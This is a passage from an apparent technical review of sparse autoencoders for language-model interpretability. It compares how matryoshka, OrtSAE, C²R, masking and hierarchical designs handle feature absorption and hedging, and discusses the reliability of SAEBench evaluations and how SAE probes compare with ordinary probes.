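L0 is an average over all latents, but each latent has its own ideal threshold for firing. For example, one latent's feature might have a strength of 2, with interference from other features reaching 0.5, while another's has a strength of 10, with interference reaching 3. A shared threshold of 2.5 would stop the first latent from firing and let the second fire on interference. No shared threshold works for both, because the first latent needs one below 2 and the second needs one of at least 3. Separate thresholds of 1 and 5 would work.

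Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this happens in BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They projected activations onto the decoder directions and plotted how often each value occurred. A latent that contains parts of many features should have sizable positive and negative projections on unrelated text, so more mixing should produce a wider peak around zero. The peak was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but the plot also had a large hump above 10.

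They interpret this as a sign that some latents had become cleaner at 750 while others had started to mix features. But the plot combines all latents, so it doesn't directly show which improved or got worse.

JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, which may explain why they did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high. The thresholds also varied more between latents as L0 increased. In the toy model, a wide range of penalty weights gave JumpReLU SAEs an L0 close to the true one, so the exact weight mattered less. *SoftSAE* (2026) instead learns how many latents should fire on each input. This helps when some inputs contain more features than others, which is a separate problem from latents needing different thresholds.

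### Absorption and hedging compared

L0 seems to affect hedging more in these experiments than in the earlier measurements, where the hedging degree changed little with L0. The two results are compatible because measuring the hedging degree involves adding latents without letting more of them fire. If the SAE hedges because too few latents can fire, adding latents doesn't remove the cause, so the measure could miss much of this mixing.

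Raising an L0 that is too low should reduce both absorption and hedging, whereas changing the width reduces one and increases the other. Shi and colleagues note that average absorption rates in the Gemma Scope SAEs reached about 0.35. The rates were lower at higher L0.

The table below builds on a comparison by Chanin and colleagues, which did not include L0.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
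| Cause | sparsity pressure, from a penalty or a limit on active latents | reconstruction loss, when the SAE has too few latents or too few can fire |
| Effect of a stronger L1 penalty | more absorption | sometimes less hedging, if the features are positively correlated without a hierarchy |
| Required relation between features | parent and child, with few exceptions | any correlation, positive or negative, including parent and child |
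| Effect on the encoder | the parent's latent stops firing when the child is present | the latent also responds to part of the correlated feature, positively or negatively |
| Effect on the decoder | the child's latent adds the parent's direction | the latent adds part of the correlated feature, much as in the encoder |
| Greater width | more absorption | less hedging |
| Higher L0 | less absorption | less hedging up to the true L0, then other incorrect mixtures |

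## Nested dictionaries and the trade between absorption and hedging

Widening an SAE increases absorption and reduces hedging, so no single width avoids both. A matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of several widths. Bussmann and colleagues designed it to add latents for specific concepts without damaging its latents for general ones.

### The nested loss

The latents of a matryoshka SAE have a fixed order, and its builder chooses a series of increasing group sizes, the last of which is the full width. The first group must reconstruct the activation on its own. Each larger group contains all the smaller ones and must do the same. Training minimizes the sum of the errors:

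loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the decoder bias. L1 versions also add a sparsity penalty for each group. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. A BatchTopK rule selects the firing latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each group uses those inside it. The earliest latents therefore contribute to all five reconstructions and the last ones to only one. This favors putting widely useful features first.

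Suppose that the latent for "starts with S" is in the first of two groups and the latent for "short" is only in the second. With feature directions of length 1 at right angles, the squared errors on the token "short" are:

| | Inner group | Full dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 0 |
| Absorption | 2 | 0 |

The inner group can't use the "short" latent, so its reconstruction always lacks that feature. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire, the reconstruction lacks both features. With five groups, a parent latent in the first and a child latent in the last, the missing parent feature adds an error of 1 to four of the five reconstructions.

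The absorption proof extends to two groups. If the parent's latent loses a share δ of its value when the child is present, the inner group's error rises by p₁₁δ², where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present. With an L1 penalty on each group, the loss of value also reduces the penalty by 2λp₁₁δ. The total is lowest at δ = λ, so a λ of 0.02 leads to only 2% absorption, whereas any positive λ leads to complete absorption in an ordinary SAE.

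This protection works only between groups. If both latents are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, so the usual incentive to absorb remains. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) likewise notes that a few groups only partly determine the order of the latents. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new group sizes at random during training, which would separate more pairs. The results were similar or slightly worse, so they kept fixed sizes for Gemma.

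### Results against ordinary SAEs

In the toy model where a standard SAE's parent latents stopped firing whenever a child feature was present, the parent latents of a matryoshka SAE of the same width stayed active. Its decoder directions matched the true features with only small errors. It was helped by a sparsity penalty that adjusted automatically to reach the true L0, which nobody knows for a language model.

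Bussmann and colleagues then studied a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, each name had its own latent, and the general latent for female words no longer fired on either name. A matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for each name, but its general latent still fired on both.

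The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Slightly worse reconstruction is expected, because absorption and splitting let a dictionary reconstruct more with the same number of firing latents. Training also took about 50% longer. When the reconstructions replaced the activations inside the language model, it predicted about as well as it did with reconstructions from other designs, at least at higher L0 values.

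Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 on 35 probing tasks that allowed one latent each. They also did much better on two tests of concept erasure. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data where, for example, profession and gender always go together. It measures whether ablating the gender latents makes the classifier better at recognizing professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether ablating one concept's latents harms the classifier for that concept and no others. These two results now carry little weight, because both tests later failed an audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

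The advantage also depends on L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that matryoshka SAEs did best at L0 values of 40 to 200, and that above 200 they were often no better than other SAEs. The decoder diagnostic for BatchTopK SAEs on this layer also reached its minimum at an L0 of about 200. The large difference in absorption at an L0 of 40 may therefore arise partly because 40 is too low for ordinary SAEs.

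Matryoshka SAEs helped less on other models. Karvonen and colleagues did not find the SCR advantage on Pythia-160M, and Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello. On synthetic data, matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark but recovered almost none in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### The inner groups hedge

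Chanin and colleagues object that the inner groups are narrow SAEs, so they should hedge. The smallest group in the Gemma comparison had 2,048 latents, within the range of widths where they measured the most hedging.

The inner latents also account for most activations. In another matryoshka SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained, with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 fired per token, and 22 of those came from the first 2,304. If the smallest group hedges, the effects will appear on nearly every token.

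Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging and absorption change the encoder of a parent's latent in opposite directions. Let d₁ be the parent's direction, d₂ the child's, and suppose that the latent's encoder direction is

d₁ + a·d₂.

When both features are present with strength 1, the latent's score is 1 + a. Under full absorption, a is −1 and the latent doesn't fire, while hedging makes a positive, so the latent fires too strongly. In a matryoshka SAE, the inner reconstruction pushes a up and the sparsity pressure on the full dictionary pushes it down, so the two errors cancel when the relative strength of these pressures is right.

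This can explain a result from Bussmann and colleagues. They blocked gradients between groups so that errors in the larger reconstructions could not change the inner latents. The pressure to absorb comes from the larger groups, so blocking these gradients should have helped. Absorption fell at low L0, but probing, SCR and the language model's predictions got worse. An inner group trained in isolation is a narrow SAE, with no pressure from the larger groups to offset its hedging.

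The cancellation applies only to the encoder. Absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction unchanged, so it can't offset the part of the child that hedging adds to that direction. Reducing that part requires giving the inner reconstruction less weight during training.

### Balancing the groups

Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each group's loss its own weight βₘ:

loss = Σₘ βₘ(‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

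Sₘ is the sparsity penalty on the first m latents, which BatchTopK versions omit. The general version is a balance matryoshka SAE. It reduces to a standard matryoshka SAE if every weight is 1, and to an ordinary SAE if every weight except the last is 0.

They tested it on four features at right angles. The parent was present 25% of the time, and each of its three children was present in 15% of those cases. The SAE had four latents, with only the parent's latent in the inner group. The weight β of that group determined which error appeared:

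| Weight of the inner group | Children's components in the parent latent's encoder |
|---|---|
| only the inner loss trains the parent's latent | positive (hedging) |
| 0.25 | close to zero |
| 0 | negative (absorption) |

With a weight of 0.25, the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly. But training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that this weight keeps the SAE near that solution without testing whether a randomly initialized SAE would reach it.

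A short calculation shows what the weight does to the decoder. Suppose that the parent's latent has the decoder direction d₁ + b·d₂ and fires with value 1 whenever the parent is present, and that the child is present in a share q of those cases. When the child is absent, both reconstructions wrongly include b·d₂, at a weighted cost of (1 + β)b². When the child is present, its own latent can complete the full reconstruction, so only the inner group has an error, which costs β(1 − b)². The average cost is lowest at

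b = βq / (1 + β − q).

For q = 0.15, b is 0.15 when only the inner loss counts, 0.08 when the inner loss has a weight of 1, and 0.03 when its weight is 0.25. Lowering the weight reduces hedging in the decoder, even though nothing in the decoder cancels it.

Absorption moves the other way. Repeating the earlier calculation for δ with a weighted inner group gives

δ = λ(1 + β) / (2β),

up to a maximum of 1. This is λ at a weight of 1 and 2.5λ at a weight of 0.25. As the weight approaches 0, absorption becomes complete.

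### Why one weight cannot suit every feature

Children of the same parent usually differ in frequency. Chanin and colleagues changed the toy model so that the three children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases. With the best weight they could find by hand, 0.17, the parent's latent still showed both hedging and absorption. It mixed in some of the most common child and partly lost the cases where the rarest child was present.

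The two formulas suggest why. At a weight of 0.17, b is about 0.003 for the rarest child, 0.04 for the middle one and 0.13 for the most common. The formula for δ doesn't contain the child's frequency, because a rarer child reduces the sparsity saved and the inner error added by the same factor. The pressure to absorb is therefore similar for all three children, while hedging is about 40 times stronger for the most common than for the rarest. A weight that balances the middle child is too low for the rare one and too high for the common one.

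Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent. But the inner group in this toy model has only one latent, so β is already that latent's own weight. A complete solution would need a different balance for each pair of inner and outer latents, a possibility they also raise. A language model would have a very large number of such pairs.

### The best multiplier on Gemma 2 2B

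Chanin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had five groups, with 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest group had a weight of 1, and each smaller group's weight was the next larger group's weight times a constant multiplier. For example, a multiplier of 0.75 gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from the smallest group to the largest.

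Chanin and colleagues trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier. SAEs with a multiplier near 0.75 outperformed both standard matryoshka SAEs and ordinary SAEs on TPP, sparse probing and feature splitting, and still scored well on absorption. SCR, however, improved at higher multipliers. They could not explain this difference, since SCR and TPP are supposed to measure the same thing.

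Without TPP and SCR, the support for a multiplier of 0.75 comes from probing and feature splitting. The audit also found that which of several similar matryoshka SAEs scored best on one-latent probing often depended on the training seed, though this is less of a concern here because each multiplier was trained with ten seeds. A bigger problem is that none of these tests measures hedging directly, so the improvement is consistent with a better balance between absorption and hedging but doesn't establish it.

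Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried and rejected unequal weights. Weighting each group by the number of latents it added improved the language model's predictions but worsened absorption and SCR. The two results are compatible because that rule reduces the inner weights much further. With their five groups, the smallest group would get about 1/17 of the largest group's weight, compared with about a third at a multiplier of 0.75.

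### Later work and public releases

Some later papers overstate how well nesting prevents absorption. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies matryoshka SAEs to models that recommend products or media, says nesting prevents absorption because later latents can't change earlier groups. But an absorption rate of 0.05 is low, not zero, and in the standard version later latents can change earlier groups because gradients flow between groups.

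Other work tries to improve on nesting. *SAE++* (2026) points out that every larger group reuses the inner latents, so a wrong direction in the smallest group can cause errors at every level. It learns separate directions for each level and proves that the total error is no larger than in a matryoshka SAE, given the same number of initial mistakes. That condition matters because a separate narrow dictionary may hedge just as much as an inner group. *Tree SAE* criticizes matryoshka SAEs for not identifying which latents are parents and children of one another.

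A LessWrong post, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, released matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B, with the same five group sizes as in the balance experiments. Training let gradients flow between groups so that some pressure to absorb would moderate the hedging. The post lists L0 and explained variance for the Gemma 2 SAEs but no absorption rates. It shows a latent from the smallest group that fires very noisily on prepositions and similar words.

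For some of these SAEs, the loss was switched from squared error to plain distance midway through training, as a possible remedy for hedging. In the one-latent model, this should work. If the parent is present alone 30% of the time and with its child 10% of the time, the average distance is lowest when the latent points exactly at the parent, because squaring no longer shrinks the small errors on the common cases. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the switch made little practical difference.

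In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger collection that covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs have up to about a million latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) states that training used "a version of Matryoshka loss" and cites earlier evidence that this loss reduces absorption. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses these SAEs, describes the loss as a weighted sum over nested widths.

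Neither the announcement nor the technical report includes an absorption measurement. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) evaluates reconstruction, how often latents fire and how well a language model can explain them. It lists whether matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma Scope*, makes a stronger claim, that matryoshka training helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws".

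Measurements would be especially useful for these SAEs. The announcement recommends about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes, and ordinary SAEs absorb most when they are wide and have a low L0. Training also penalized latents that fire often. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Under that limit, a latent for a feature present on 25% of tokens would have to miss at least three fifths of those tokens. The penalty could therefore create gaps in the most general latents, which nesting is meant to protect.

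## Other training objectives designed to reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the general latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. Other methods instead change the similarity between latents, the training text, the weights carried over from earlier runs, or how the encoder chooses latents. The papers that report absorption scores for these methods do not measure hedging, so the methods' effect on hedging has to be inferred from theory.

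### Pushing decoder directions apart

If a parent and child feature are at right angles, full absorption raises the cosine similarity between their latents' decoder directions from 0 to 0.71. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalize this similarity directly. They add one term to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

γ × average over all latents i of (maxⱼ cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ))²

The maximum selects the other latent j whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent i. Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents would be slow, so each training step splits the latents at random into eight groups and compares them only within each group.

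The penalty applies to the decoder, but it should also change which tokens the latents fire on. If the "short" latent can't supply the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short", or the reconstruction loses that direction.

Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs on layer 20 of two language models at an L0 of 70:

| | Gemma 2 2B: absorption | Gemma 2 2B: variance explained | Llama 3 8B: absorption | Llama 3 8B: variance explained |
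|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.070 | 0.762 |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.022 | 0.722 |

OrtSAE removes a little over half of the measured absorption with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The matryoshka SAE removes far more absorption but loses about five to seven times as much explained variance as OrtSAE.

In one example, a latent in the BatchTopK SAE fired only on the token "Queen". Korznikov and colleagues could rebuild its decoder direction almost exactly from two separate OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. The BatchTopK latent had apparently absorbed the more general concept of royal titles.

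This penalty does not account for how often latents fire. Absorption lowers the SAE's training loss more when the child feature is more frequent, so a penalty strong enough to prevent absorption by a rare child may be too weak for a common one.

### Weighting the penalty by activity

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, use a related penalty that does depend on how latents fire. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and add

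ρ²(‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖),

averaged over all latents. Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. Zᵢ lists the values of latent i on every activation in a training batch, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the length of that list as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squares.

Their argument is that ordinary sparsity penalties treat each activation separately, and that adding up lengths over a batch can reverse the preference for absorption. Take 100 activations from the earlier four-feature model. The parent is present alone on 20 of them and with its child on 5, and all decoder directions have length 1:

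| | Sum of latent values (L1) | Sum of lengths over the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 = 7.24 |
| Full absorption | 20 + 7.07 = 27.07 | √20 + √10 = 7.63 |

The L1 penalty is lower with full absorption, while the sum of lengths is lower with separate latents. But the sum of lengths is lowest, at 7.07, when the child's latent has absorbed a third of the parent.

In general, let A be the sum of squared parent strengths where the parent is alone, and B the sum of squared child strengths. The sum of lengths discourages further absorption only once the absorbed share exceeds

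1 / (1 + √(A/B)).

Jin and colleagues found that the median A/B in a trained SAE was about 82, which puts this threshold at 10%. Of the absorbing pairs they checked, 88% were above their thresholds, and the others showed little absorption.

If the true features are orthogonal, ρ is zero for separate latents, so the factor ρ² makes the whole penalty zero for them and positive for any amount of absorption. In practice, C²R therefore resembles OrtSAE but penalizes latents more if they fire often or strongly. Its weaker penalty on rare latents may explain why only 0.9% of its latents died, compared with 4.6% in OrtSAE.

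Jin and colleagues trained each design five times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last column measures how well the language model's predictions survive when reconstructions replace the activations, with 1 as a perfect score:

| | Absorption | Preserved predictions |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.962 |
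| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.960 |

C²R cuts absorption by about two thirds with no visible downside. Jin and colleagues describe its absorption as the best in this comparison, but the matryoshka SAE does better in their own results. It also does better on Llama 3 8B, with a score of 0.035 compared to 0.041 for C²R.

C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is less certain because the intervals overlap, though it appears in all six settings tested, which varied the model, layer and training text. However, the paper uses the strongest C²R penalty that left reconstruction intact and reports no similar search for OrtSAE.

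Absorption also falls as the penalty's weight increases, which supports a causal link. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered absorption from 0.193 to 0.059. At a weight of 10, absorption fell further, but reconstruction began to worsen.

### What these penalties might do to hedging

Korznikov and colleagues criticize matryoshka SAEs for hedging and present OrtSAE as free of this problem. But a single dictionary also hedges if it has too few latents or if its L0 is too low.

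Penalties on decoder similarity act on much the same quantity as c_dec, the decoder diagnostic for a wrong L0. They should discourage many latents from mixing in the same feature, but not a mixture confined to a single latent, which c_dec also misses.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties could also create errors by pushing apart latents for distinct features whose true directions are similar.

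*MetaSAEs* (2026) proposes a more selective penalty. The method trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and penalizes directions that the second SAE can reconstruct from a few parts. This targets directions such as "short" plus "starts with S", rather than any pair of similar directions.

### Masking tokens in the training text

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, leave the loss unchanged and alter the text. They replace each token with "..." with 30% probability before the language model reads a passage, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. They argue that absorption relies on features regularly occurring together, and that masking disrupts those patterns.

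They added masking to matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. They report scores for which higher is better. Subtracting these from 100 gives the following absorption rates:

| L0 | Pythia-160M, no masking | Pythia-160M, masking | Gemma 2 2B, no masking | Gemma 2 2B, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 8.4% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 80 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
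| 160 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

At an L0 of 20, masking worsened reconstruction only slightly, with explained variance falling from 72.2% to 71.3% on Pythia and from 53.5% to 53.1% on Gemma. More masking lowered absorption further but also reduced explained variance more. Masking half of the tokens on Pythia gave 10.4% absorption and 69.5% explained variance.

The evidence that masking reduces absorption is limited. Masking reduced absorption at every L0 only on Pythia-160M, which is too small for the absorption test to be reliable. On Gemma, absorption got worse at the two higher L0 values. Each comparison also seems to rest on a single training run.

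The explanation is also doubtful, at least for spelling. "Short" and "starts with S" are features of the same token, so masking removes both or neither. Masking never produces an example with "short" but not "starts with S", and in the absorption proof, complete absorption would be penalized only if such examples occurred.

A higher effective L0 could explain part of the improvement. Under BatchTopK, if the masked positions use few latents, the remaining tokens can use more. In the extreme case where masked positions use none, an L0 of 20 leaves about 29 latents per remaining token. On Pythia, linear interpolation between the unmasked results at L0 values of 20 and 40 gives 11.5% absorption at 29, matching the result with masking. The match is probably partly luck, since masked positions must use some latents. The drop in explained variance also counts against this explanation, because extra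 latents should improve reconstruction. Comparing SAEs that have the same L0 on ordinary text would help settle the question.

Masking weakens the correlations between features that occur together because of context, so it might reduce hedging between them. But a dictionary of 4,096 latents is in the size range where Chanin and colleagues measured especially high hedging on Gemma 2 2B, so low absorption scores alone are weak evidence that these latents are clean.

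### Reusing latents from earlier runs

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to carry general latents from one training run to the next. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Train a matryoshka SAE.
2. Score each latent in the smallest group by its estimated effect on the language model's next-token loss. The estimate multiplies the latent's value by the slope of the loss along its decoder direction. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
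3. Copy the encoder directions of this set, called the core, into a new SAE and freeze them. Reset everything else, including the biases and the whole decoder.

Seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 500 million tokens, produced 197 latents that were in the core after both of the last two cycles. New SAEs with 65,536 latents and various L0 values then used the encoder directions of these 197 latents.

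The method should reduce absorption for two reasons. Absorption tilts the encoder direction of a parent's latent away from its child, which can't happen when the direction is frozen. In the main version of the method, core latents are also exempt from the limit on active latents, so silencing one doesn't free a slot for another latent. But the frozen directions come from SAEs trained under sparsity pressure, so they may already include some absorption. They may also include hedging, since they come from the smallest group of a matryoshka SAE.

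A control experiment suggests that the distilled core is useful, because the SAE kept using it during training but almost completely stopped using a random core of the same size. The absorption scores are better than those of ordinary matryoshka SAEs, but the paper reports them only as curves. The main comparison is also uneven, because exempting the core from the L0 limit increases the total number of firing latents. A version with the same L0 limit as the baseline showed similar trends.

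The evidence doesn't show which concepts the method protects. The core contains only 0.3% of the latents, chosen for their effect on next-token prediction, and it may not include latents for first letters.

### Building hierarchy into the encoder

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each general latent its own small SAE. The small SAE runs only when the general latent is active, so a "corgi" latent in the "dog" latent's SAE can't fire unless the "dog" latent does. At most one latent in each small SAE can fire at a time. In one example from a trained model, the SAE under a marriage latent had latents for divorce, engagement and weddings.

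This design removes much of the incentive for absorption, because the sublatent doesn't take a slot that another general latent could use. Absorption can still happen if "corgi" gets a general latent of its own. A sublatent could also carry part of the "dog" direction, allowing the value of the "dog" latent to shrink.

Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and found better reconstruction than with a standard TopK SAE. Their loss includes the reconstruction error of the general latents alone, with a weight of 0.1. This term works much like the loss on the inner group of a matryoshka SAE, so the general latents should hedge somewhat if there are too few of them.

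*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces matching pursuit SAEs, whose encoder subtracts each chosen latent's contribution before picking the next, so each new latent has to explain something the previous one did not. The aim is to keep different levels of a hierarchy separate while allowing related features on the same level to overlap.

However, sequential selection doesn't rule out absorption. With the latents from the earlier tied-weights example, the combined latent matches best when both features are present and leaves nothing for the parent's latent to reconstruct. This takes one step instead of two, so limiting the number of steps still favors absorption.

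Another proposal is to choose among SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the latent values at a given accuracy. Naming a firing latent takes more bits in a wider dictionary, so this criterion discourages needless splitting. Its effect on absorption depends on the code. In the four-feature model, a code that treats the parent's and child's latents separately needs 1.10 bits per activation to record which of them fire without absorption and 1.01 with it, so the criterion favors absorption. A code that uses the dependence between the latents needs 0.99 bits in both cases, so the criterion doesn't favor either.

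### The audit of SAEBench

Most of these gains rest on SAEBench scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited six of the benchmark's evaluations: TPP, SCR, two versions of sparse probing, RAVEL and autointerp. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without affecting others. In autointerp, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires.

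To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread of the scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be for a single run of each to show a reliable difference:

| Evaluation | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 tasks | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
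| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ablating 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, ablating 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

Chanin also tested whether three types of evaluation measure how well an SAE recovers known features. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on synthetic data and compared their scores with how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. Probing scores correlated fairly well with this match, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 on tasks that combined features inside and outside the SAE's expected range. TPP at its usual setting of 10 ablated latents had a correlation of about zero. SCR at the same setting scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 ablated latents, SCR tended to rank better SAEs lower.

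The remaining test tracked scores during training, when scores on a useful measure should generally improve. With 500 ablated latents, both TPP and SCR scores declined. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these measures. Korznikov, Jin, Narayanaswamy and their colleagues all cite gains on them, so that part of their evidence is weak.

The training runs also show that similar SAEs are hard to compare. Chanin trained four variants of a matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested levels, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants better than chance. Those seven were four reconstruction measures, two probing scores and one RAVEL score. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. Rankings from different measures agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different (an average correlation of 0.44) but hardly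 at all among the matryoshka variants (0.08).

Probing and autointerp also can't detect a parent's direction in a child's decoder, or the part of hedging that affects the decoder, because their scores depend only on when latents fire. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents, both scores stayed the same within noise.

### How far to trust the absorption scores

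Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it measures one specific failure rather than general quality. Its reliability is therefore largely untested, although the five training runs by Jin and colleagues give some idea of the noise. Their intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.015 to 0.02 for the SAEs without nesting and 0.005 for the matryoshka SAE. By Chanin's formula, a difference between single runs would have to exceed roughly 0.06 to 0.08 for the SAEs without nesting, and 0.02 for the matryoshka SAE, to be distinguishable from noise.

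The reductions from C²R and OrtSAE on Gemma 2 2B exceed this threshold, but the difference between the two methods does not. For masking, only the two results at an L0 of 20 exceed it, and one of those is on Pythia-160M. The threshold is rough because the noise may differ between models and L0 values.

Another concern is that penalties on decoder similarity may shrink the chance overlaps that inflate the average SAEBench score. In the earlier example where these overlaps alone gave a score of 0.20, halving the overlaps lowers the score to 0.11, even though the main latent fires exactly as before. Reporting the recall of the letter latents would show how much of the improvement comes from latents that now fire where they should.

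An ablation by Jin and colleagues shows that a low absorption score can also accompany a worse dictionary. When they applied the C²R penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only the most similar ones, absorption fell to 0.026, lower than with the full method. But the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbor rose to 0.57, compared with 0.33 in the BatchTopK baseline, and reconstruction got worse.

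## Effects on classification, steering and circuit analysis

People use latents to detect concepts, steer a model's output, and trace how a model computes an answer. A lower absorption score is useful only if absorption harms these uses. In theory, both absorption and hedging should harm all three, but few experiments separate that harm from the effects of an SAE's other flaws.

### Misses that do not average out

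Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to detect US cities but doesn't fire on "New York" or "Detroit", because each of these has its own latent. Suppose that a collection of articles mentions US cities 1,000 times, including 30 mentions of New York and 20 of Detroit, and that the latent fires on all the others. Its recall is 950/1,000, or 95%. A second detector also has a recall of 95%, but its misses are random and independent. The two differ greatly on an article that names Detroit five times and no other US city:

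| | Random misses | Absorbed misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on all 1,000 mentions | 95% | 95% |
| Recall on "Detroit" | about 95% | 0% |
| Chance of missing all five mentions in the article | about 1 in 3 million | 100% |

Repeated mentions of a city make up for random misses but not for absorption, because the absorbed latent misses the same city every time. Its recall also depends on the text. In a local newspaper where half of the city mentions are of Detroit, its recall would fall to 50% or less, while the detector that misses at random would stay at 95%.

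Adding the "New York" and "Detroit" latents to the classifier would fix the problem, but only if someone knows they are needed. Training examples that never mention Detroit don't show that the "Detroit" latent is needed, so a classifier trained on them would do well on similar text but fail on text that mentions Detroit. A linear probe on the activations avoids this problem because the "US city" direction is also present at "Detroit".

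Hedging produces a different kind of systematic error. For example, a latent might have the encoder direction (0.96, 0.29), where the first coordinate is its own feature and the second is a correlated one, and fire when its score exceeds 1. If only the correlated feature is present with strength 4, the score is 1.16 and the latent fires wrongly. If the second feature is instead anti-correlated, its coordinate is negative, and the latent can miss cases where both features are present. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods, but they did not measure how much of the gap it explains.

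### SAE latents against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of SAE latents with ordinary probes. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations.

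"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's existing methods improves classification. For each task, the study chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. On mislabeled training data, where the study compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, they again gave no benefit.

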